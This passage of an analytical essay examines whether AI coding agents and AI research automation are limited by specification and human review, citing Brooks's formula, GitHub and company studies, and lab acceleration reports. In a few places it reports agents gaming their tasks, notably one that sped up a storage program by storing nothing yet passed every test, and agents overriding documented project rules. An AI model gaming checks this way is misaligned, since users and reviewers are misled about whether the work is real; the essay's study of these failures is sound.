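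Dijkstra supported this with the history of mathematics. He thought Greek mathematics got stuck because the Greeks worked in words and pictures. After later mathematicians invented good symbols, schoolchildren could do what had once taken a genius. He suggested that ordinary language feels natural because it lets us easily say things "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also doubted that a machine that understood ordinary language would save anyone work, since communication between people and machines would then take more effort on both sides.

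The kind of nonsense he meant is easy to find. The rule "Every employee has a manager, who is also an employee" sounds reasonable for a staff database, but it requires the chief executive to report either to herself or to someone below her.

The usual reply is that a language model still writes its program in a formal language. If an agent builds a database that enforces the rule about managers, the first attempt to add an employee will fail because no manager exists yet. The agent can then find the contradiction and suggest an exception for the chief executive. The user gets most of the protection Dijkstra valued without writing the formal text.

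Balzer and colleagues had already pointed out that specifications start out informal whatever the computer accepts. A manager who wants a staff database will first describe it in ordinary English. If the computer requires formal notation, a programmer has to find any contradictions while translating that description, and programmers can miss them too. Users also don't have to use English for everything just because the computer accepts it. Rich and Waters noted that experts often prefer formulas or circuit diagrams even when talking to each other, and a user can give those to a language model as well.

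Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as difficult to use as to make. They were difficult to make, but people with no training now use them to write small programs.

The reply works for instructions that contradict themselves or make the program crash, but not when the instruction makes sense, the program runs, and the result still isn't what the user needed. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a feature that retries the payment. This is a standard remedy, and the agent can write it correctly and test that it retries. But the shop's records show that when a payment times out, the bank has usually charged the customer already and only the confirmation is missing, so the new feature charges people twice.

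Asking the owner might not have helped, because the owner didn't know about the lost confirmations. The agent had to check the payment records before following the instruction. Such cases seem to be common. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real exchanges between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have worked out 52% from the project itself.

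To measure this ability, the researchers built 64 tasks in software engineering and research, each with five requirements. The first instruction covered at most two of the five, but an agent could discover the rest from the project's code, its records or a test run. With all five requirements written down, eight leading models succeeded on 61% to 83% of the tasks. With only the first instruction, they succeeded on 3% to 28%. The models then had three more attempts, each after a simulated user described something that had gone wrong, such as a double charge, and their success rates rose to between 23% and 63%.

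These tasks are harder than ordinary requests because the researchers designed each one around things the user didn't know. The researchers also didn't test the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra. But the models they did test could do most of the tasks when given the full requirements, so the large drop comes mainly from failing to discover what was missing. On the first attempt, agents told to treat the user's request as evidence of what the project needed met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements than agents told to follow the request literally.

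Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts, some of them by much weaker models. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project and kept following its own. In 21, the agent ran a check that showed the problem but never fixed it. In another 10, the agent acted on the user's mistaken belief even though the project's records contradicted it.

Customary defaults are most dangerous in projects that depart from custom, as the shop's payment system did. A programmer who writes the retry feature by hand may also overlook the double charge. But Rich and Waters' programmer had to decide how to handle minus signs in order to finish EvalOctal, while someone who gives an agent the same description may never learn that this decision was needed.

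## Whether deciding what to build and checking it still limit automation

A language model can now do most of the translating from ordinary language into code that earlier tools left to programmers. This may have removed the obstacle that kept programmers necessary, or progress may now be limited by how fast people can decide what to build and check what the model produces. A 1986 argument for the second possibility includes a formula for how much a faster tool can help.

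### Brooks's argument

Fred Brooks, who had managed one of IBM's largest software projects, predicted in his essay *No Silver Bullet* that no single new technology or management technique would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He called a difficulty essential if it lay in the problem itself and accidental if it came from the tools. *Let's talk about LLMs* (2026), by the programmer James Bennett, gives memory management as an example of an accidental difficulty, because some languages make programmers reserve and release memory by hand while others do it automatically. Deciding exactly what data a program needs and what it should do with them is an essential difficulty. Brooks thought making and testing these decisions was the hard part of building software.

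Suppose a tool can't speed up a share e of the work but makes the rest k times as fast. A job that used to take one hour then takes e + (1 − e)/k hours, so the total speed-up is 1/(e + (1 − e)/k).

If essential work takes up half of a 100-hour job (e = 0.5) and a tool makes the rest 10 times faster (k = 10), the job takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8. If essential work takes up only a tenth (e = 0.1), the job takes 10 + 9 = 19 hours, a speed-up of about 5.3. Making the tool faster helps less and less, because the speed-up can never exceed 1/e, which is 2 in the first case and 10 in the second. This is why Brooks wrote that removing all the accidental work would not bring a tenfold gain unless it took up more than nine-tenths of programmers' effort.

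Bennett thinks the argument applies to language models. In an earlier book, Brooks advised managers to expect five-sixths of the time on a software task to go to work other than coding. If that other work got no faster, a tool that wrote code instantly would make the whole task only 1.2 times as fast. Bennett finds this plausible because he spends most of his time asking people what they want, drafting specifications, testing prototypes and reviewing. He also quotes the head of the software company Tailscale, who complained that Claude may write a change in 3 minutes instead of 30, but a colleague still takes five hours to review it. In that case the total falls from 330 minutes to 303, a speed-up of about 9%.

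Brooks's limit applies to speed, though, and not directly to jobs. In the first example above, a company whose customers wanted no more software than before would need 45% fewer programmer hours. Many programmers could therefore lose their jobs even if the limit on speed is low, although the company would still need some.

### How large the fixed share is

Brooks believed that the essential, conceptual work already took most of programmers' time. If it took at least half, all later tools together could at most double productivity. He reviewed the kinds of tool he knew and judged each one either ineffective or nearly exhausted. In *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020), the programmer Dan Luu objects that Brooks asserted the size of the essential share without measuring it. Luu argues that nobody can set such a limit without foreseeing every future tool and every problem that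 people don't yet attempt because their tools are too slow.

One of Luu's counterexamples is Windows 2000, which Microsoft built about a decade after Brooks's essay. To work on a separate version, its developers had to copy the entire source code and later combine the copies by hand. As a result, a team of 5,000 could add only about 100 changes on a good day. Luu thinks faster computers and better tools for combining and testing changes could easily have sped this up tenfold. Brooks had expected little from faster computers and did not foresee how much the other tools would help.

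Luu also describes two jobs of his own, searching a very large set of logs and analysing how efficiently his company's software used its computers. He found hardly any essential difficulty in either, and did not believe that it could make up more than 1% of the work. A share of 1% would raise the limit from 2 to 100. But in both jobs one engineer knew what he wanted to find out and could judge the answer himself. A payroll system has to satisfy accountants, managers and tax inspectors, and agreeing on what it should do may take much longer. Luu's examples show that the share varies and that Brooks's figure was a guess, but they don't give a better figure for software in general.

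Bennett suspects that many mature kinds of programming have less than a doubling left to gain. He bases this on experience, so his estimate is no better measured than Brooks's half or Luu's 1%.

Language models create another difficulty for the argument, because a tool may be able to speed up essential work. Brooks counted specification, design and testing as essential because they would remain in any programming language, but coding agents now propose designs, write tests and ask clients about missing requirements. So the e in the formula should be the share of the work that people still have to do, which may shrink as models improve. Bennett's calculation works only if language models mainly speed up coding, which is the claim he hears most often from their promoters.

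Sirqueira and Faciroli reply that as AI makes coding easier, the difficulty shifts to requirements and validation, which take a larger share of people's effort. Rich and Waters similarly expected programming to continue in new forms. But part of that larger share comes only from the drop in coding time. In the 100-hour job, the fixed work goes from half of the total to 91% of it while still taking 50 hours, so a growing share doesn't show that AI has become more dependent on people.

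Sirqueira and Faciroli also cite a review of 39 studies, most of which reported higher productivity. However, about 59% of the studies were exploratory, and only 15% looked at more than three aspects of productivity. Larger studies have since measured how much of the extra code becomes finished software.

### From more code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools included autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and return a proposed change.

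The table gives the change in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a request for others to review changes and add them to a project, and a release is a version the developer publishes for people to use.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
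| Interactive agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | No estimate |

Together, the tools raised commits by about 180%, the number of projects by about 50% and releases by about 30%. The figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with people's effort. They fitted it to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. In the fitted model, if one stage produces A times as much, the next produces (0.75A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) times as much, which never exceeds about 1.59 however large A is. The gain shrinks at each of the five steps from code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. According to the model, even unlimited code would raise releases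 by only about 9% if AI helped with nothing else.

Demirer and colleagues stress that the model is highly simplified, but it is still useful for comparison. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, more than double what unlimited code alone would achieve in the model. This suggests that agents also help with later stages, for example by documenting changes or pointing reviewers to relevant code. But releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code and hardly at all among those who adopted either of two rival tools. Claude Code's users may have been more skilled to begin with.

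Developers are releasing more apps, but total use of new apps hasn't risen yet. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before. The proportion with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% over 2025. Total downloads of new Android apps and Chrome browser extensions didn't rise either. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether this is because the extra apps are worse or because people have no more time than before to look for new ones.

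App stores also leave out software that companies use internally and programs that people write for themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) looks instead at the packages of reusable code that programmers publish for each other. It reports that growth in new packages jumped to 23% on the main registry for Python and 123% on the one for Rust after coding agents arrived in early 2025. These counts don't show how many of the packages are usable or whether agents caused the increase.

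### Who checks the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how reviewers coped when a mid-sized software firm tried to double its engineers' output. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced a target of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

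The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, about 2.1 times as many. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, allowing for anything that affected the whole company in the same month. By this stricter method, AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive. This estimate is less certain than one from a randomized trial, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

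The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022. In older codebases the increase was 12%, which is statistically uncertain.

Reviewers could not keep up because the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to handle. The company gave much of the checking to AI, which reviewed about 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end. The share that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%.

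There was no obvious drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes did not lead to noticeably more bug fixes. But neither measure would reveal a security hole that nobody had found, or a design that will be expensive to maintain in two years. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. He and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound.

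The company's experience suggests that human review limits automation partly because organisations choose to require it. If managers had insisted that a person examine every change, output would probably have grown more slowly. The review they gave up was less thorough than one might infer from the 89% figure, because most pull requests received no written comment from a person even before the target.

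Other companies may have had more trouble. Bennett cites a 2026 report by CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests its customers' code. The success rate of attempts to update the main version of a program fell to 70.8%, the lowest in more than five years and below the recommended 90%. Most teams completed little or no more work than before. A failed attempt means more work for a person or an agent, but it doesn't necessarily mean that users received faulty software, since automatic checks had detected the problem.

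Sometimes using AI takes more time than it saves. In a randomized trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

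Brooks's formula leaves out any new work that a tool creates. If e is 0.5 and k is 10, the tool saves 45% of the original time. A developer who spends more than that on writing instructions, waiting and correcting the result will finish later than one working by hand.

The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to current ones. METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new participants took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

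All these developers could correct the AI's work before submitting it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) assessed agents' work without that help. It used changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark with automatic tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. The agents had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human contributor normally would, so METR doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on their ability.

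Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has built a benchmark that measures whether a project's maintainer would accept a code change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). The second version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and stricter criteria. A change gets zero if it fails any criterion the graders consider indispensable, and otherwise earns points for how well it meets the rest. At the second version's launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

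These scores show that the best agents still fall well short of maintainers' standards on hard tasks when nobody helps them, but they are not acceptance rates. An agent could score 45% by failing an indispensable criterion on four tasks out of ten and earning three-quarters of the points on the other six. Cognition also reports from its work on Devin that models struggle to work out what users intend and to respect unstated constraints, so people still have to step in.

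### The Bun rewrite

Agents have been much more impressive when someone had already decided what to build. In 2026, they rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days and 6,778 commits, and cost about $165,000 at list prices.

In Brooks's terms, most of this work was accidental, because the program was supposed to do the same things in a different language. The old version was a nearly complete specification. If it was unclear what Bun should do with a damaged file, an agent could give the file to the old version and copy the result. It could also run both versions on the same input and look for differences. The shop owner who asked for a payment retry had no old version to compare the new feature with.

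Brooks's formula allows very large gains in such a case. If people do only 1% of the work and agents do the rest 100 times as fast, the speed-up is about 50. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a fast rewrite doesn't contradict the much smaller gains in releases. The Bun rewrite is strong evidence that AI can write most of the code for a large program, but much weaker evidence that AI can decide what the program should do when given only a few sentences from a manager.

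Even with an existing program to copy, someone has to make sure the tests cover everything important. Bennett describes how the internet company Cloudflare used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites. One agent reviewed the code and another addressed the first agent's comments. The first public release could not run even the standard starting application, and researchers found security flaws in it. According to one report of the flaws, the team had decided which features to include and copied the tests for those. This left out some of Next.js's existing tests for rare failures, including one that checked whether a component failed safely.

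### Lasting limits or temporary delays

Some researchers expect people to remain the limit on automation because no written requirement can capture everything people want. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a data-storage program. Its version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it stored nothing. The test data were predictable, so the program could regenerate each value on request, and nobody had specified that it must store the data users gave it.

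A mathematical proof that the program met its requirements would not have helped, as Parnas had argued about missile defence. People also discover some of what they want only when something goes wrong. For example, a manager may realise that large refunds need a person's approval only after an agent has paid one out. Krentsel and colleagues conclude that human judgement and realistic testing will be the main bottlenecks as coding becomes cheap.

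Krentsel and colleagues show that nobody can guarantee that a set of requirements is complete. That is also true when people write the code, and companies still build useful software. To replace a programmer, an agent would only have to notice and correct gaps in the requirements about as well as the programmer does. Krentsel and colleagues also want people to keep authority over high-stakes decisions. Companies or governments may insist on that, but it would be a choice about responsibility rather than a limit on what agents can do.

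Using more agents as reviewers only partly helps, because they may all rely on the same incomplete requirements. In *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, De La Cruz (2026) expects engineers to spend more of their time stating what they want and supervising agents. The paper draws largely on public statements by well-known researchers and programmers, which are better evidence of what those people expect than of what will happen.

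Mert Demirer, one of the economists who studied the GitHub developers, attributes the bottlenecks partly to companies still using working methods designed before AI. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports his suggestion that companies make teams smaller and move people to the later stages, such as combining, releasing and maintaining software. Similarly, the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only after the companies reorganised work and trained staff. The company that He and colleagues studied also adapted gradually, with developers producing about 12% more when they first used AI but taking around nine months to double their output.

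Better models may also help. Demirer and colleagues separately examined people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The increase in these users' commits shrank at first and then levelled off, but it grew sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. People who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model did not change, showed no similar rise. This suggests that the models improved as well as the users, although He and colleagues could not separate the two effects in their company's data.

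Bennett objects to dismissing disappointing studies because they tested old models, since enthusiasts have called one new model after another revolutionary. That history is a good reason to distrust the announcements, but a weaker reason to apply results from old tools to new ones, because the measured gain in commits has grown with each generation. His narrower claim has held up better so far, since none of these studies found anything close to a tenfold increase in finished software.

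If the bottlenecks were only temporary, releases should eventually catch up with commits, but there was little sign of this by early 2026. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, while interactive agents raised commits by 109% and releases by 20%. Agents increased releases more than autocomplete did, but releases kept up no better with commits. But companies had been using agents for little more than a year by then, and models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had not come out.

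Checking software looks easier to automate than deciding what to build. One company moved much of its code review to machines in less than a year without an obvious loss of quality. Deciding what to build will probably need people for longer, because an agent can't find out what its user wants if the user doesn't know yet, though seeing working versions sooner may help the user decide.

Weak demand would also limit how much software companies produce. But while a shortage of reviewers gives companies a reason to employ more people who can review code, weak demand means they can use faster tools to produce the same amount with fewer people. So the flat use of new apps may help explain why AI hasn't led to much more successful software, but it is not a reason to expect programmers to keep their jobs.

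## Whether the programming record applies to AI research

None of the seven waves of programming tools was meant to automate research, so their failures are only indirect evidence about forecasts that AI will do AI research. They have some bearing because AI researchers write a lot of code. If AI can't write and repair the code for its own experiments, it can't do the research without people. Someone who gives AI a 40% chance of handling all that coding by 2030 can't consistently give it more than a 40% chance of fully automating AI research by then. The chance could be much lower, since research includes work other than coding.

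### I. J. Good's forecasts

The closest older forecasts came from I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist. He expected that once people built a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" of progress would follow. Muehlhauser quotes four forecasts with dates.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, if anyone built it within a century | The range ran from about 1972 to 1989, and nobody had built one |
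| 1962 | Machines would bring an explosive development in science in 1978 | It didn't happen |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" was more likely than not by the end of the century | Nobody had built one by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine would arrive around 1994, give or take ten years | Nobody had built one by 2004 |

By an ultraintelligent machine, Good meant one that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

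All four dates were wrong, but they are closer to one failure than to four because one person made them all as he revised his opinion. Between 1959 and 1970, his central estimate moved from 1979 to 1994. In 1959 he also predicted that someone would probably build the machine within 100 years, a claim that remains open until 2059.

In Good's forecast, people first had to build a machine that could design machines, and each machine would then speed up the design of the next. In 1962 he thought the main problem in the first step was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With more money, people would then build the equivalent of a human baby, and with slightly more, a baby Newton, which they could educate and ask to design a larger and more economical machine. He put the cost at between $50 million and $5 billion.

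Nobody completed the first step by any of the dates he predicted, so the second was never tested. His record is a good reason to distrust predicted dates for the first machine that can do research, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast research will go once machines are doing some of it, as they are now.

### What research needs besides code

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides AI research into six phases to describe how the company's staff use coding agents. The phases are deciding what to work on, designing ideas and experiments, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. Most programming belongs to the building phase.

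Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to test 20 ideas a month, and one in ten improves its models, so it finds two improvements a month. If agents then propose 200 ideas and write the code for all of them at once, the laboratory can still test only 20 and finds the same two improvements. If better judgement in choosing ideas raises the success rate to one in five, the laboratory finds four improvements a month, as many as it would find by doubling its chips instead.

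Better code can also get more research out of the same chips. An agent that halves the computing power each test needs doubles the number of tests researchers can run, and one that catches a bug early prevents a wasted run. But a training run that takes a week still takes a week, even if an agent wrote its code in a minute. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as others disappear.

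Someone also has to judge the results. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and a model's score can rise because the test questions were in its training data. A researcher who misses either problem may base the next month's work on a wrong conclusion.

OpenAI's agents do little of the deciding. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text they produced in August, and the company says people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The share of text exaggerates how small a part planning plays in their work, since one sentence can end a project that took 10,000 lines of code. Even so, by the company's own account, people still handle the first phase.

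### What the laboratories report

Outsiders know about the automation of AI research mostly from what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these releases patchy and concludes that existing evidence isn't enough to measure or forecast it. Several companies have since published figures, but they measure different things.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) also reported the 26% figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led.

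If people had spent no time on that 26% and everything else had taken as long as before, Brooks's formula would give a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. The growth since February is more informative than the level, because a model that overrates its own work would inflate both figures, and this bias could produce the rise only if it grew over those six months.

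Surveying employees may not work any better. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) found that an employee survey provided little evidence about the level of risk from automated research. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research, such as its 2025 trial with programmers, had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their own work.

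OpenAI first measured its agents' activity. By mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, and each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the extra running time isn't evidence of a matching gain in scientific output. OpenAI also had more computing power than before, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

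A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), comes closer to measuring useful work. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but they failed 75% of complex tasks on the code that serves finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

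The low figure is for programming, so some obstacles to automating AI research are difficult software engineering problems. The 46% also covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent. If they held back tasks they expected it to fail, agents could have done much less than 46% of all research tasks of that length. Agents needed more help with longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

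OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The research system is more advanced than anything in the programming record, but by definition people still decide what it should do.

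Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 article in Decrypt. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

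Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at DeepMind, gave a different account in an interview published on November 29. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in the weeks between the two statements. But the October account rests on a measurement over time, and Redwood Research's advice to trust precise official claims over executives' remarks also favours it. DeepMind's experience also suggests that AI can write most of a laboratory's code without noticeably speeding up its research.

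### METR's estimate of the pace of progress

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

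It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

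The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress may have been slower on tasks without them.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model. So AI's share of the acceleration seems to come mostly from helping people work faster. Lifland and colleagues took the estimate to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7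 times as fast as it had been historically, so they shortened their forecasts.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into its training and how efficiently the training uses it. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power grows no faster, doubling the total from two units to four would require efficiency to contribute three, so it would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

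Improving efficiency takes computing power to test ideas as well as researchers' labour. Cotra's simple model weights the two equally, with the rate of improvement proportional to the square root of their product. With the same number of chips, improving twice as fast takes four times the labour, and three times as fast takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI must now be making researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12.

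The tenfold figure depends on the model's assumptions. With a labour exponent of two-thirds instead of a half, a threefold improvement would take about five times the labour instead of nine. Redwood Research guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fivefold speed-up in labour would be enough to double overall progress. Both the tenfold and fivefold figures are far above the gains in finished software that Demirer and colleagues measured on GitHub, although those data covered earlier AI models and ordinary programmers.

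Readers can't check the central finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. They have to rely on METR's judgement, which is still better evidence than a company's own announcement.

In this case the company had announced a lower figure. In its public risk report in August, it described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. The company considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the speed-up had passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

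Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The sceptics' argument from testimony assumes that companies gain by exaggerating automation, but a company with such a policy may also have a reason to understate it.

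### Mathematical proofs and research proposals

AI has made its most impressive discoveries where a machine or a short calculation can check the answer. By July 2026, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. According to the conjecture, if a rule uses polynomials to send each point in a space to another point, and a quantity called its Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, then another polynomial rule can undo it. The counterexample shows this is false in three or more dimensions.

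A mathematician can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that the rule sends two different points to the same place, so the rule cannot be undone. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute-force search.

Longer proofs need more elaborate checking. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that nobody can compute a matrix's permanent, a close relative of the determinant, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean,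 a program that checks each step mechanically.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses the problem people had in mind, the same limitation Parnas found in proofs about software. That limitation mattered little here, because mathematicians had agreed decades earlier on what they wanted proved. The AI therefore had a complete specification and a reliable test, which the old version of Bun also provided for the agents that rewrote it. The discoveries are strong evidence that AI can find solutions experts had missed, but mathematicians had already chosen the questions.

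Choosing a research project is harder to test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety experiments experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test kept only judgements they felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs. An experienced researcher would agree with the final labels on an estimated 77% of these pairs, while the best model, Fable 5, agreed on 60%.

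Random guessing would score 50% on average and would reach 60% on the 92 pairs about one time in 25. The best of several models is more likely to reach 60% by luck than any single model is. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

TASTE measures agreement with experts and can't show which experiments would have succeeded. A model that picked a good idea the experts disliked would lose a point. But if the experts' strong preferences are even somewhat reliable, a model with good judgement should agree with them clearly more than half the time.

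Models have done better on smaller decisions. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's proposed next step with the human researcher's choice. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. By that point in a session, someone had already chosen the question and produced some results, so Claude had far more information than a model reading two proposals.

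### How hard research is to specify

A sceptic can argue that research is an extreme case of the work that earlier tools left to programmers, because its goals are even harder to specify in advance. A company ordering an accounting system can list much of what the system must do, because accountants already know the rules. Nobody can describe a discovery that way before making it, and the first result often changes the question.

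Research also gives an agent more opportunities to satisfy the wording of a request but miss its purpose. Krentsel and colleagues' agent made a data-storage program six times as fast by having it store nothing. An agent told to raise a model's test score could similarly find a change that improves the model only on that test. The person who set the task might not notice, because they might not know what the right answer looked like.

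On the other hand, an AI laboratory is an unusually easy customer for software. The people who want an experiment can usually read its code, so they don't need a programmer to translate for them. Many of their goals are already numbers, such as the error a model makes on text it hasn't seen, the cost of a training run or the share of test problems it solves. An agent can change the training method, run a small experiment and check whether the number improved. The researchers can also judge the result themselves, as Dan Luu could when he searched his company's logs.

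A laboratory also avoids some of the delays that held back ordinary software. A new phone app has to find users, but a laboratory can start using a faster training program the day it works. It can also spend far more on AI than most programmers' employers would. In mid-August, the top tenth of OpenAI's research staff by AI use each used more than $7,000 worth a day at list prices.

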